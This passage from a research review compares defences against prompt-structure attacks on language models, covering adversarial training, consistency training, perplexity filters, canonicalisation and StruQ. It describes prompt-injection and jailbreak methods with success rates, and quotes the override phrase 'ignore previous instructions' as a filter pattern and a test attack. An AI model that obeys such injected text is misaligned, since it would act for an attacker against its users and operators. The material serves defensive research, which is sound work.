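This table favours swapping the examples. The program adds random noise and sharpens the values until they are close to 0 or 1, which gives a definite order. Because every step is smooth, the gradient of the language model's loss can pass back through the table and train the network that produced it.

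The two networks train against each other with the objective

min_θ max_φ [ L(θ, φ) − β · H(φ) ]

where φ is the weights of the proposing network and H is the entropy of its table, which is high when the values are far from 0 and 1. Without this penalty, the network could raise the loss by blending the examples into a meaningless mixture instead of reordering them.

Chen, Shen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 1,950 items from 13 tasks and tested it on 400 items from four others. The table shows scores out of 100, mostly based on word overlap with the correct answer. They found the worst-order score by trying every order for each item.

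| Solved examples | Training | Average over orders | Worst order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ordinary | 57.3 | 49.4 | 7.9 |
| 2 | Random orders | 57.5 | 48.6 | 8.9 |
| 2 | PEARL | 62.9 | 56.4 | 6.5 |
| 3 | Ordinary | 57.8 | 38.3 | 19.5 |
| 3 | Random orders | 56.1 | 39.7 | 16.4 |
| 3 | PEARL | 63.1 | 46.9 | 16.2 |
| 4 | Ordinary | 59.7 | 30.6 | 29.1 |
| 4 | Random orders | 57.7 | 31.8 | 25.9 |
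| 4 | PEARL | 63.1 | 39.6 | 23.5 |

PEARL raised the score on the worst ordering of a prompt's examples by 7 to 9 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and this improvement held on unfamiliar tasks. It also raised the average score. The gap between the average and worst-order scores, which measures how much the order matters, was only 0.2 to 2.4 points smaller than after training on random orders, so most of PEARL's advantage over random shuffling comes from better answers in general. An attacker who could choose the order of four examples could still lower the score by more than a third.

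The improvement also extended to longer prompts. After training on prompts with five examples, the model scored 28.2 in the worst case on prompts with 64, compared with 20.6 after ordinary training. The average scores were 70.4 and 68.1, respectively. The worst-case scores come from a tiny sample of the roughly 10⁸⁹ possible orderings of 64 examples, so the true ones are probably lower.

The effect appears much larger in a separate experiment, in which Chen, Shen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch to infer a linear function from solved examples. With five examples, PEARL cut the worst-order error from 5.03 to 1.33 and the average error from 1.28 to 0.87. But a program that always answered zero would have an average error of 1 on this measure, whatever the order. Some of the gain may therefore come from more cautious answers, which are less sensitive to order because they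 make less use of the examples.

PEARL is the closest available test of adversarial training against rearrangement. It shows that the benefit can carry over to new tasks and to orders the model cannot have seen in training. No study covered here trains against one kind of rearrangement and tests on another, so none shows whether training on the order of examples also protects against moving a passage, shuffling answer options or changing separators. Chen, Shen and colleagues suggest using PEARL for sets of documents but do not test this.

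### Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing

Four solved examples can be ordered in only 24 ways, but a request has an almost unlimited number of paraphrases. To avoid searching through them, *Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) uses Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing (LAP), which changes the model's hidden states instead of its prompt and treats the change as if it were a rewording of the request.

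The idea came from an experiment in which Llama-2-13B-chat answered 100 requests and ten paraphrases of each. The experiment compared the model's hidden states for each original request with those for the paraphrase that produced the worst answer. Answer quality tended to fall more when the states were further apart, though the link was modest, with a rank correlation of 0.36.

LAP's inner loop looks for the largest change δ to the hidden states that leaves the loss almost the same:

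maximise ‖δ‖ subject to |J_δ − J₀| ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, J₀ is the loss on the reference answer without it, and J_δ is the loss with it. The limit ε is a proxy for preserving meaning, since Fu and Barez reason that a paraphrase with the same meaning should not greatly increase the loss.

To apply the limit, the program minimises

−‖δ‖ + λ · (|J_δ − J₀| − ε)

and raises the penalty λ whenever the loss increases by more than ε. Suppose ε is 0.05. One change has size 3 and raises the loss by 0.03, while another has size 5 and raises it by 0.40. When λ is 1, the formula gives −3.02 and −4.65, so the program prefers the larger change even though it breaks the limit. When λ has grown to 10, the values are −3.20 and −1.50, and the program prefers the smaller one.

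The outer loop then adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss with δ held fixed. Fu and Barez combined this with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, a collection of requests with highly rated answers.

This inner loop is designed to maximise the size of the change to the hidden states while keeping the loss nearly constant, so it does not solve the "max" in the adversarial training formula. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning but makes the model fail would raise the loss on the correct answer, so the limit on the loss would exclude it. The method can help only if training on large, harmless changes to the hidden states prepares the model for real paraphrases that make it fail.

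The test used RobustAlpaca, a set of 100 requests with ten paraphrases each. GPT-4o mini judged how likely each reply was to be better than GPT-4's reply to the original request. The worst win rate is the lowest result among each request's paraphrases, averaged over the requests. The table gives the win rates in per cent. The figures for Llama-2-13B cover 40 of the 100 requests.

| Training | Llama-3-8B: average | Llama-3-8B: worst | Mistral-7B: average | Mistral-7B: worst | Llama-2-13B: average | Llama-2-13B: worst |
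|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.39 | 1.44 | 12.62 | 0.01 | 13.24 | 0.04 |
| With 10,000 added paraphrases | 13.75 | 1.77 | 12.38 | 1.64 | 13.34 | 2.50 |
| Consistency training | 11.64 | 3.09 | 10.50 | 1.00 | 12.99 | 1.36 |
| LAP | 15.48 | 1.99 | 14.05 | 1.59 | 14.08 | 4.01 |

LAP raised the worst win rate by 0.6 to 4.0 points over ordinary fine-tuning and slightly raised the average. But consistency training had a higher worst win rate on Llama-3-8B, and simply adding paraphrases did about as well as LAP on Mistral-7B.

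These gains are too small to be reliable. The 0.55-point improvement on Llama-3-8B amounts to about half a request out of 100. Another experiment on the same model and benchmark puts LAP's worst win rate at 4.98%, and the unexplained difference between the two LAP results is larger than LAP's gain on that model. The models also generated their replies with some randomness, so even ten replies to the same prompt would vary in quality, and the lowest score would partly reflect chance.

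### Hidden states and real prompts

A change to the hidden states can reproduce a reordering exactly. Suppose two orders of a prompt have the same number of tokens. If δ is the difference between their hidden states at some layer, adding it to the original run makes every later layer compute what it would have computed for the reordered prompt. (A layout with extra line breaks or labels has a different number of tokens, so its states do not match up one to one.)

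However, nothing in LAP's search directs it towards such a change. The number of possible prompts of any given length is limited, while hidden states can take a practically continuous range of values, so almost every change the search could find corresponds to no real prompt. The loss limit makes the search even less likely to find one of the harmful reorderings.

Training on hidden-state changes that no real prompt produces could still help if they resembled the changes real prompts cause. Researchers could test this by recording how hidden states shift under many known reorderings and checking whether LAP's changes point in similar directions. Fu and Barez did not run this test. They distinguish robustness to templates from robustness to paraphrased requests and mainly study the latter, so their results give no direct evidence about prompt structure.

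### Matching the model's states on clean and altered prompts

Another approach trains the model to process two real prompts alike. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, paired "clean" prompts that a model handled well with "wrapped" versions containing misleading text. In some wrapped prompts, the user favoured a wrong answer, which can lead a model to agree (sycophancy). Others disguised a harmful request.

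They compared two kinds of consistency training. Bias-augmented Consistency Training (BCT), an earlier method, trains the model to give the wrapped prompt the same reply that it gave to the clean one. Their own method, Activation Consistency Training (ACT), trains the model to have the same hidden states for both prompts:

L = Σ_ℓ Σ_t ‖ h_θ(wrapped)[ℓ, t] − h₀(clean)[ℓ, t] ‖²

Here h_θ is the hidden state of the model in training, h₀ is the hidden state of a frozen copy from before training, ℓ is the layer and t is the token. If a state had only two numbers, (1.0, 0.5) for the clean prompt and (0.4, 1.3) for the wrapped one, its contribution to the loss would be 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The frozen copy provides a fixed target, so the model cannot lower the loss by changing its states for both prompts.

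The sum covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because training on every position made the model unstable. These final tokens can attend to the whole prompt, so matching their states across the two prompts teaches the model to reduce the influence of the misleading text before them.

BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy by similar amounts. But when Gemini 2.5 Flash received disguised harmful requests with its reasoning turned off, the attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time after BCT and 38.1% after ACT, averaged over two tests. BCT also made the model less willing to answer harmless requests that looked suspicious. It answered 75.5% of them after BCT, compared with 88.3% after ACT.

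### Fixed attacks and attackers that learn

In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) trained five reasoning models with both methods and got a different result. BCT trained each model to reproduce its whole reasoning and reply, often thousands of tokens. ACT used only about six tokens, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's turn. They also included harmless prompts in the training for both methods to protect ordinary performance.

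The prompt-injection experiment used 500 prompts with injected instructions and 500 harmless ones. It tested the models first on fixed attack patterns and then against attackers trained on the defended models. Each attacker was a small language model that wrote text to insert in the prompt and received a reward when the target obeyed that text. It trained on about 19,200 attempts against one target, then had eight attempts at each new example.

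The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on AlpacaFarm, a set of ordinary instructions. Each fixed attack pattern was tried once per example, while a trained attacker counted as successful if any of its eight attempts worked.

| Model | Fixed: no defence | Fixed: ACT | Fixed: BCT | Trained: no defence | Trained: ACT | Trained: BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 100.0 | 63.0 | 80.6 |
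| Qwen3-8B | 64.8 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 96.3 | 59.3 | 94.4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.6 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 90.9 | 49.5 | 42.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.3 | 39.3 | 27.6 | 100.0 | 37.0 | 57.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 76.9 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 100.0 | 96.3 | 98.1 |

(The paper gives slightly different results for the trained attackers on Phi-4 and Gemma in another place, including 100% for both defences on Gemma.)

Both defences look almost perfect against the fixed attacks on three of the models. On Qwen3-8B, BCT blocked 97.5% of the fixed attacks but failed against the trained attacker on 94% of the examples. ACT held up better on most models but still failed on more than half of the examples for three of them. Some of the increase in failures comes from the trained attacker's extra attempts. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of success, at least one of eight attempts would succeed about 61% of the time, close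 to the result for ACT on Qwen3-8B.

Even the trained attackers do not find the worst case. On gpt-oss-20b with ACT, the trained attacker succeeded on 37.0% of the examples in eight attempts, while the fixed patterns succeeded 39.3% of the time in one attempt. An attacker could have used the fixed patterns, so a better search would have found more failures.

ACT worked better against disguised harmful requests, after training each model on about 100 pairs. The trained attackers here could revise their requests after reading the target's replies, with up to 40 attempts per request. The table again gives the percentage of successful attacks.

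| Model | Fixed: no defence | Fixed: ACT | Fixed: BCT | Trained: no defence | Trained: ACT | Trained: BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2 | 2.4 | 51.0 | 100 | 14 | 36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 0.0 | 18.4 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 97 | 0 | 15 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.2 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 94 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5 | 11.2 | 14.3 | 88 | 33 | 57 |

### The cost to ordinary answers

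Shah and colleagues describe the loss of usefulness as small, but it matters more for a defence meant to prevent wrong answers. Training with ACT lowered MMLU accuracy by 1.8 to 8.2 points when it targeted injected instructions, with the largest loss on gpt-oss-20b, and by 2.7 to 7.9 points when it targeted harmful requests. GPT-4.1's average spread across ten formats was only 3.2 points in Seleznyov and colleagues' experiment, so for a model like that, this defence could lower accuracy more than a bad format does.

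The loss of accuracy from BCT depended more on the model and the attack. BCT on harmful requests lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 points, but BCT on injected instructions lowered Phi-4's MMLU accuracy by 17.8 points and its accuracy on a set of simple classification tasks from 69.6% to 6.7%.

A blocked attack also doesn't guarantee a useful answer. On gpt-oss-20b with ACT, all eight attack attempts failed on 63% of the examples, but the model completed the user's task without obeying the attacker in at least one attempt on only 39.8%. So on at least 23% of the examples, the attacker never succeeded and the user never got a satisfactory answer. With BCT, the attacker succeeded more often, but the model completed the task at least once on 68.5% of the examples. A small language model judged whether the task was complete, so these figures are approximate.

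### From refusing requests to answering correctly

ACT's loss isn't specific to harmful requests, so a developer could apply it to reordered prompts. In the ferry example, the passage-first prompt (CQO) would be the clean version and the question-first prompt (QOC) the altered one. Both prompts end with the same line, after the passage, so training could match the hidden states at that line.

Some evidence suggests that the right internal states can correct a model's answer. When Irpan and colleagues copied the states from clean prompts into Gemma 2 2B's runs on wrapped prompts, the model resisted the user's wrong suggestion on 86% of questions, up from 49%. Ok and Lee's similar experiment with passage order improved accuracy in some model families but not all. However, copying states into a run is much easier than training a model to produce them. When Sadrieh used CoIN to make the states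 at the end of equivalent prompts more alike, the answers did not become more consistent.

Success against harmful requests is also a poor guide to whether training can make a model answer correctly in every layout, because refusal is the same basic response to every request. Shah and colleagues averaged the changes that ACT had made to Qwen3-8B's hidden states into a single direction. Adding enough of this direction to the undefended model made it refuse all the disguised requests, and subtracting it from the defended model removed nearly all refusals. The effect was less clear-cut on the other models. No single direction could make a model choose 10:15 for the ferry question and Nairobi for a question about Kenya, because the model must find and use the relevant facts in each prompt.

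In one test, Shah and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that accepted the harmful request, and the ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time. This suggests that ACT settles the decision before the model starts to reason. That helps with refusals but could hurt question answering. Reasoning removed most of the difference between CQO and QOC in Gemini 3 Flash, and a model that settled on an answer before reasoning might lose that benefit.

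Consistency training also needs a clean prompt that the model handles correctly. For a disguised harmful request, the clean prompt is the plain request, which the model already refuses. When two templates are equally ordinary, neither is the obvious choice, and the better one can change from question to question. The developer would need the correct answers to choose a good target for each question. Without them, the developer would have to rely on a majority vote and risk training the model to repeat its errors in every layout.

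In all these tests, the altered prompts also contained text the model should ignore. A reordered prompt contains only text the model needs, so a model that learned to ignore more of its input could become more consistent but less accurate. Any test of ACT on prompt structure should therefore report accuracy in every layout as well as agreement between layouts.

Such a test should also search for bad layouts again after training, because the separators that made a model fail beforehand may have become harmless while others have become worse. When a prompt contains only a few solved examples, a program can find the worst order by trying every one on the trained model, as Chen, Shen and colleagues did. For templates, FormatSpread or an attacker trained on the defended model could do the search, though either could miss the worst template.

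## Filtering and rewriting prompts before the model sees them

An operator who cannot retrain a model can still put a program in front of it that filters out suspicious prompts or rewrites every prompt into one fixed structure, which is called canonicalisation. Filters work best on attacks that add strange or hostile text, which a rearranged prompt does not contain. Canonicalisation is better suited to rearranged prompts, as long as the program can identify each part of the prompt.

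### What a filter can measure

The simplest filters search for known patterns, such as the phrase "ignore previous instructions". Others use a classifier, a model that developers train on labelled examples to score each prompt for gibberish or injected commands. A perplexity filter needs no examples of attacks. It uses a language model to measure how improbable the text is:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

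Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely choices.

The operator then blocks every prompt whose perplexity is above some threshold. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used the lowest threshold that let all of its unaltered prompts through. A short string of gibberish barely changes the perplexity of a long prompt, so some filters also calculate the perplexity of short windows of text.

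*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested both versions, using ten-token windows, on gibberish strings produced by an optimisation program. Both caught every string, but they also flagged about one in ten ordinary requests. Code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) questions whether one threshold can suit every topic. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) adds technical documents, multilingual text and jargon to these examples. But the method needs little extra computation, because a model already calculates these probabilities when it processes a prompt.

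Perplexity filters do badly against fluent attacks. The filter in *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) flagged none of 3,000 records at any of five thresholds, although 346 of the records were successful jailbreaks. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested perplexity on fluent documents that make a retrieval system's answers less useful, which is closer to the aim of a prompt-structure attack. The study reports how often a hostile document has higher perplexity than a clean one (50% is chance level). The figure was 54.8% and 76.0% on two sets of general questions. It was only 19.7% on financial questions, because the hostile documents were more fluent than real financial writing.

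### Why a rearranged prompt looks ordinary

Reordering a prompt leaves every sentence intact, so only the tokens near the joins are likely to become much less probable. Suppose a 40-token prompt has a perplexity of 12, and moving a passage makes three tokens ten times less probable. The prompt's perplexity rises to 12 × 10^(3/40) = 14.3, and the perplexity of a ten-token window containing all three rises from 12 to 24. Adding 20 tokens of gibberish instead, each with a probability of 1 in 5,000, would raise the prompt's perplexity to 90, and a window containing only gibberish would have a perplexity of 5,000.

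The clean financial passages in *Beyond Explicit Refusals* had an average perplexity of 20.1, so a threshold low enough to catch the reordered prompt would also block much normal text. A sorted list of reviews would be even harder to catch, because grouping similar reviews may make each one easier to predict.

A pattern filter could block layouts that the operator knows to be bad, such as question marks separating solved examples in GPT-4o prompts. But the operator would need a separate list for each model, and replacing a bad separator helps the user more than refusing the prompt.

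A classifier would need examples of arrangements that make the model fail. Sadrieh found that the same arrangement can worsen the model's answer to one question and improve its answer to another. The classifier would therefore have to predict how the model will answer each question, which is much harder than recognising hostile text.

### Two studies of damaging prompts

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) divided prompts into five components, such as the main instruction and the solved examples, and altered one at a time in *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* The five models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, were generally most vulnerable to changes in the main instruction. All the alterations affected wording, spelling or content, so the study does not measure the effect of order.

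The abstract describes perplexity filtering as a way to keep the altered prompts plausible. In practice, the researchers kept the 20% of prompts whose perplexity had risen most, because these made the models fail more often. On a programming task, GPT-4o's failure rates for different alterations ranged from 40.5% to 64% before this selection and from 52.5% to 72.5% after it. (The rates were also high in a control group with no meaningful component altered, so many of the failures may have had other causes.)

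These results suggest that a perplexity filter might catch some of the most damaging alterations, but Zheng, Li and colleagues did not test one. They also measured how much perplexity rose compared with the original prompt, which a filter on a live service does not have.

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals*, looked for short pieces of text that make a model less useful when added to a harmless request. They chose one piece for each of four open models and added it unchanged to every question in nine benchmarks, and scores fell by 40.2 points on average. Scores fell by only 6.5 points when they instead used the most damaging item for each model and benchmark from a pool of changes to spelling, wording, punctuation and spacing.

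The study tests no filter and says only that its findings "can support detection and mitigation". Once an operator has identified a piece of text that an attacker reuses, a pattern filter could easily block it. However, all 80 of the top-ranked pieces the researchers examined lowered average scores, so blocking one would leave many others.

The failures may be easier to detect. In a sample of 250 failures per model, 88% of Qwen's were abnormally short replies and 97% of Mistral's were long and off-topic. A program that checks outputs could catch many of these. But 61% of Llama's failures were wrong answers in the proper form, and prompt-structure attacks usually produce the same kind of failure.

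### Most alarms would be false

Even an accurate filter raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and a filter detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of ordinary prompts. These figures are illustrative, and 95% is generous for rearranged prompts. Out of 100,000 prompts, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
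| Attacks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Ordinary prompts | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 flagged prompts, or 4.5%, are attacks. If the filter wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary prompts, as the early perplexity filters did, the share would fall to 0.9%. The false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.1% for half of the flagged prompts to be attacks.

A filter for unusual structure would be unlikely to come close to that rate, because innocent users also structure their prompts in unusual ways. They ask a question and then paste in a document, add a forgotten detail at the end, or copy text from a program that removes the line breaks.

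Blocking flagged prompts would therefore mostly affect ordinary users. The operator could instead run a consistency check on them, which would take only 2,093 extra calls per 100,000 prompts if the check used one extra order. Or it could repair the structure of every prompt, without having to guess who is attacking.

### Sending every prompt in one order

Canonicalisation is simple when an application collects the passage, question and options in separate fields. The program can always assemble them in the same way:

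```
prompt = "Context: "  + passage  + "\n"
       + "Question: " + question + "\n"
       + "Options: "  + options  + "\n"
```

The model then always receives the passage first (CQO), the order that scored about 15 points higher than QOC in Ok and Lee's tests. Let c be the program that rewrites the prompt and f the model. If x and x′ are two arrangements of the same fields, then

c(x) = c(x′), and therefore f(c(x)) = f(c(x′))

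An attacker gains nothing by changing the order, because the model receives an identical prompt each time. The defence needs no training or extra model calls, and it works with a commercial model.

The model remains just as sensitive to prompt structure. If the fixed template works badly for some question, every user who asks that question gets the bad result. An operator who changes the task or the model also has to test the template again, a drawback that Sadrieh attributes to run-time remedies in general.

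The guarantee does not cover how text is arranged inside a field. If the program sorted a field's reviews alphabetically, for example, an attacker could control a review's position by choosing its first word. Random shuffling avoids this, as it does for answer options.

Cleaning up the text inside a field carries more risk. Zheng, Li and colleagues recommend removing special characters, standardising spaces and correcting spelling, but they did not test these measures. One of their own tasks is to find how many changes a password needs to become strong, and a spelling corrector could alter the password before the model sees it. Standardising spaces can also break Python code, in which indentation has meaning.

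A program that rewrites prompts should use a fixed order and fixed separators, though the order may matter more. *PromptPrism* (2025) found that changing the order of a prompt's parts significantly affected the results of several models, but not those of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Changing separators had no significant effect. In Su and colleagues' tests, however, the separators between solved examples made a large difference.

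### StruQ: keeping instructions and data apart

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) built a system to stop injected instructions by enforcing a fixed structure, even when an attacker writes part of the prompt. They compare it to the standard defence against a similar attack on databases. In that defence, the application sends the command and the user's data separately, so the database cannot mistake one for the other.

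In StruQ, a program called the front end receives the instruction and the data separately and puts them into a fixed template. The template separates the parts with reserved tokens added to the model's vocabulary. The front end deletes any text in the data that would become one of these tokens.

The filter deletes markers repeatedly until none remain, because removing one marker can create another. If the marker were END, deleting it once from "EENDND" would leave "END".

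The model must also learn what the structure means. The researchers fine-tuned two base models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, on a set of instructions with correct responses. They left half of the examples unchanged. In most of the others, they inserted a second instruction into the data, sometimes after a fake marker and a fake reply, while the correct response still answered only the first instruction. (Examples without data stayed as they were.)

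They then tested the models on 208 requests with an injected command to print a certain phrase. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Llama, no defence | Llama, StruQ | Mistral, no defence | Mistral, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instruction alone | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| "Ignore previous instructions" | 12 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Fake reply with the real markers | 96 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
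| Fake reply with similar markers (best variant) | 96 | 1 | 96 | 1 |
| Text refined by another language model | 97 | 9 | 100 | 36 |
| Text optimised with the model's gradients | 97 | 58 | 99 | 56 |

StruQ stopped nearly all the handwritten attacks and had little effect on the quality of ordinary answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, the defended Llama's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 67.6% of the time, compared with 67.2% without the defence. Mistral's figure fell from 80.0% to 78.7% with the defence. The optimised attacks still succeeded more than half the time, but they required access to the model's gradients and about 256,000 queries per example.

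The training was essential, because changing the prompt alone left an ordinary Llama model vulnerable. The attack that used a fake reply with real markers still succeeded 85% of the time when the data was in quotation marks, and 83% when a warning came before the data. Repeating the original instruction after the data reduced the success rate to 39%. The warning and the repeated instruction had different wording, so their position may explain only part of the difference.

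Chen, Piet and colleagues also tried training a model to reject prompts with unfamiliar markers, in effect making it a filter for structure. The model rejected some harmless prompts, and its score for ordinary answers fell to 60.3%. The most successful attack in this test worked 70% of the time, compared with 41% on the undefended model.

None of these experiments measures order effects. StruQ stops an attacker from changing the template, but the attacker can still rearrange the data. Its template puts the instruction before the data, so a reading-comprehension question would come before its passage, as in QOC. A developer could put the data first and retrain the model, but the paper doesn't test whether accuracy would improve.

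### When users write the whole prompt

StruQ does not recommend its defence for chatbots, because users are unlikely to mark which parts of their messages are instructions and which are data. A program that puts free text into a fixed order first needs a parser to identify each part. A parser based on labels could mistake a line in the passage that begins with "Question:" for the user's question. A parser based on a language model can make subtler errors, and the text it is sorting may mislead it.

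Zheng, Li and colleagues describe two cases in which GPT-4o failed to sort a prompt into its components. In one, it labelled the main request as an example. In the other, it left out two sentences, including the one with the password it was supposed to sort. An application that rebuilt the prompt from that result would have given the model no password to assess.

The paper's own parser first splits the prompt into sentences with ordinary code. A language model then labels each sentence, using up to two sentences on either side as context, and a second pass labels any it missed. With GPT-4o, the parser labelled every sentence correctly in 100% of the test prompts, compared with an average of 88% with Gemma3-12B. These prompts had clearly defined components and were not written to mislead the parser, so messy or hostile messages would probably cause more errors.

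Even rare parser errors can outweigh the benefit. If attacks make up one prompt in 1,000 and the parser garbles 1% of prompts, it damages about ten ordinary prompts for every attack. The parser is more useful if many ordinary users also put the question first. In a service where 20% of prompts are in QOC order, the benefit would equal the harm at a parser error rate of about 4%, based on Ok and Lee's average scores and assuming that a garbled prompt always leads to a wrong answer.

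When a rewrite should only reorder sentences, a program can compare the sentences before and after and keep the original prompt if any are missing or new. This check would have caught GPT-4o's omission but not its wrong label. Rewriting in new words is harder to check. *Conversational User-AI Intervention* (2025), a study of automatic rewriting, instructed the rewriting model to keep all relevant information, state whether it had added anything, and rate how plausible its assumptions were. The model's statements are weaker evidence than a sentence comparison because they come from the same model that may have made the mistake.

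None of the studies named here uses a program to put free text into a fixed order and then measures the model's answers. The closest evidence comes from Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, who found that rewritten instructions did not reliably help models count 2,000 items when the items stayed in the same order.

A direct test would give a model the same questions in many orders, with and without the parser. It should include passages written to confuse the parser, and report both the score on the worst template and the number of correct answers that became wrong after rewriting.
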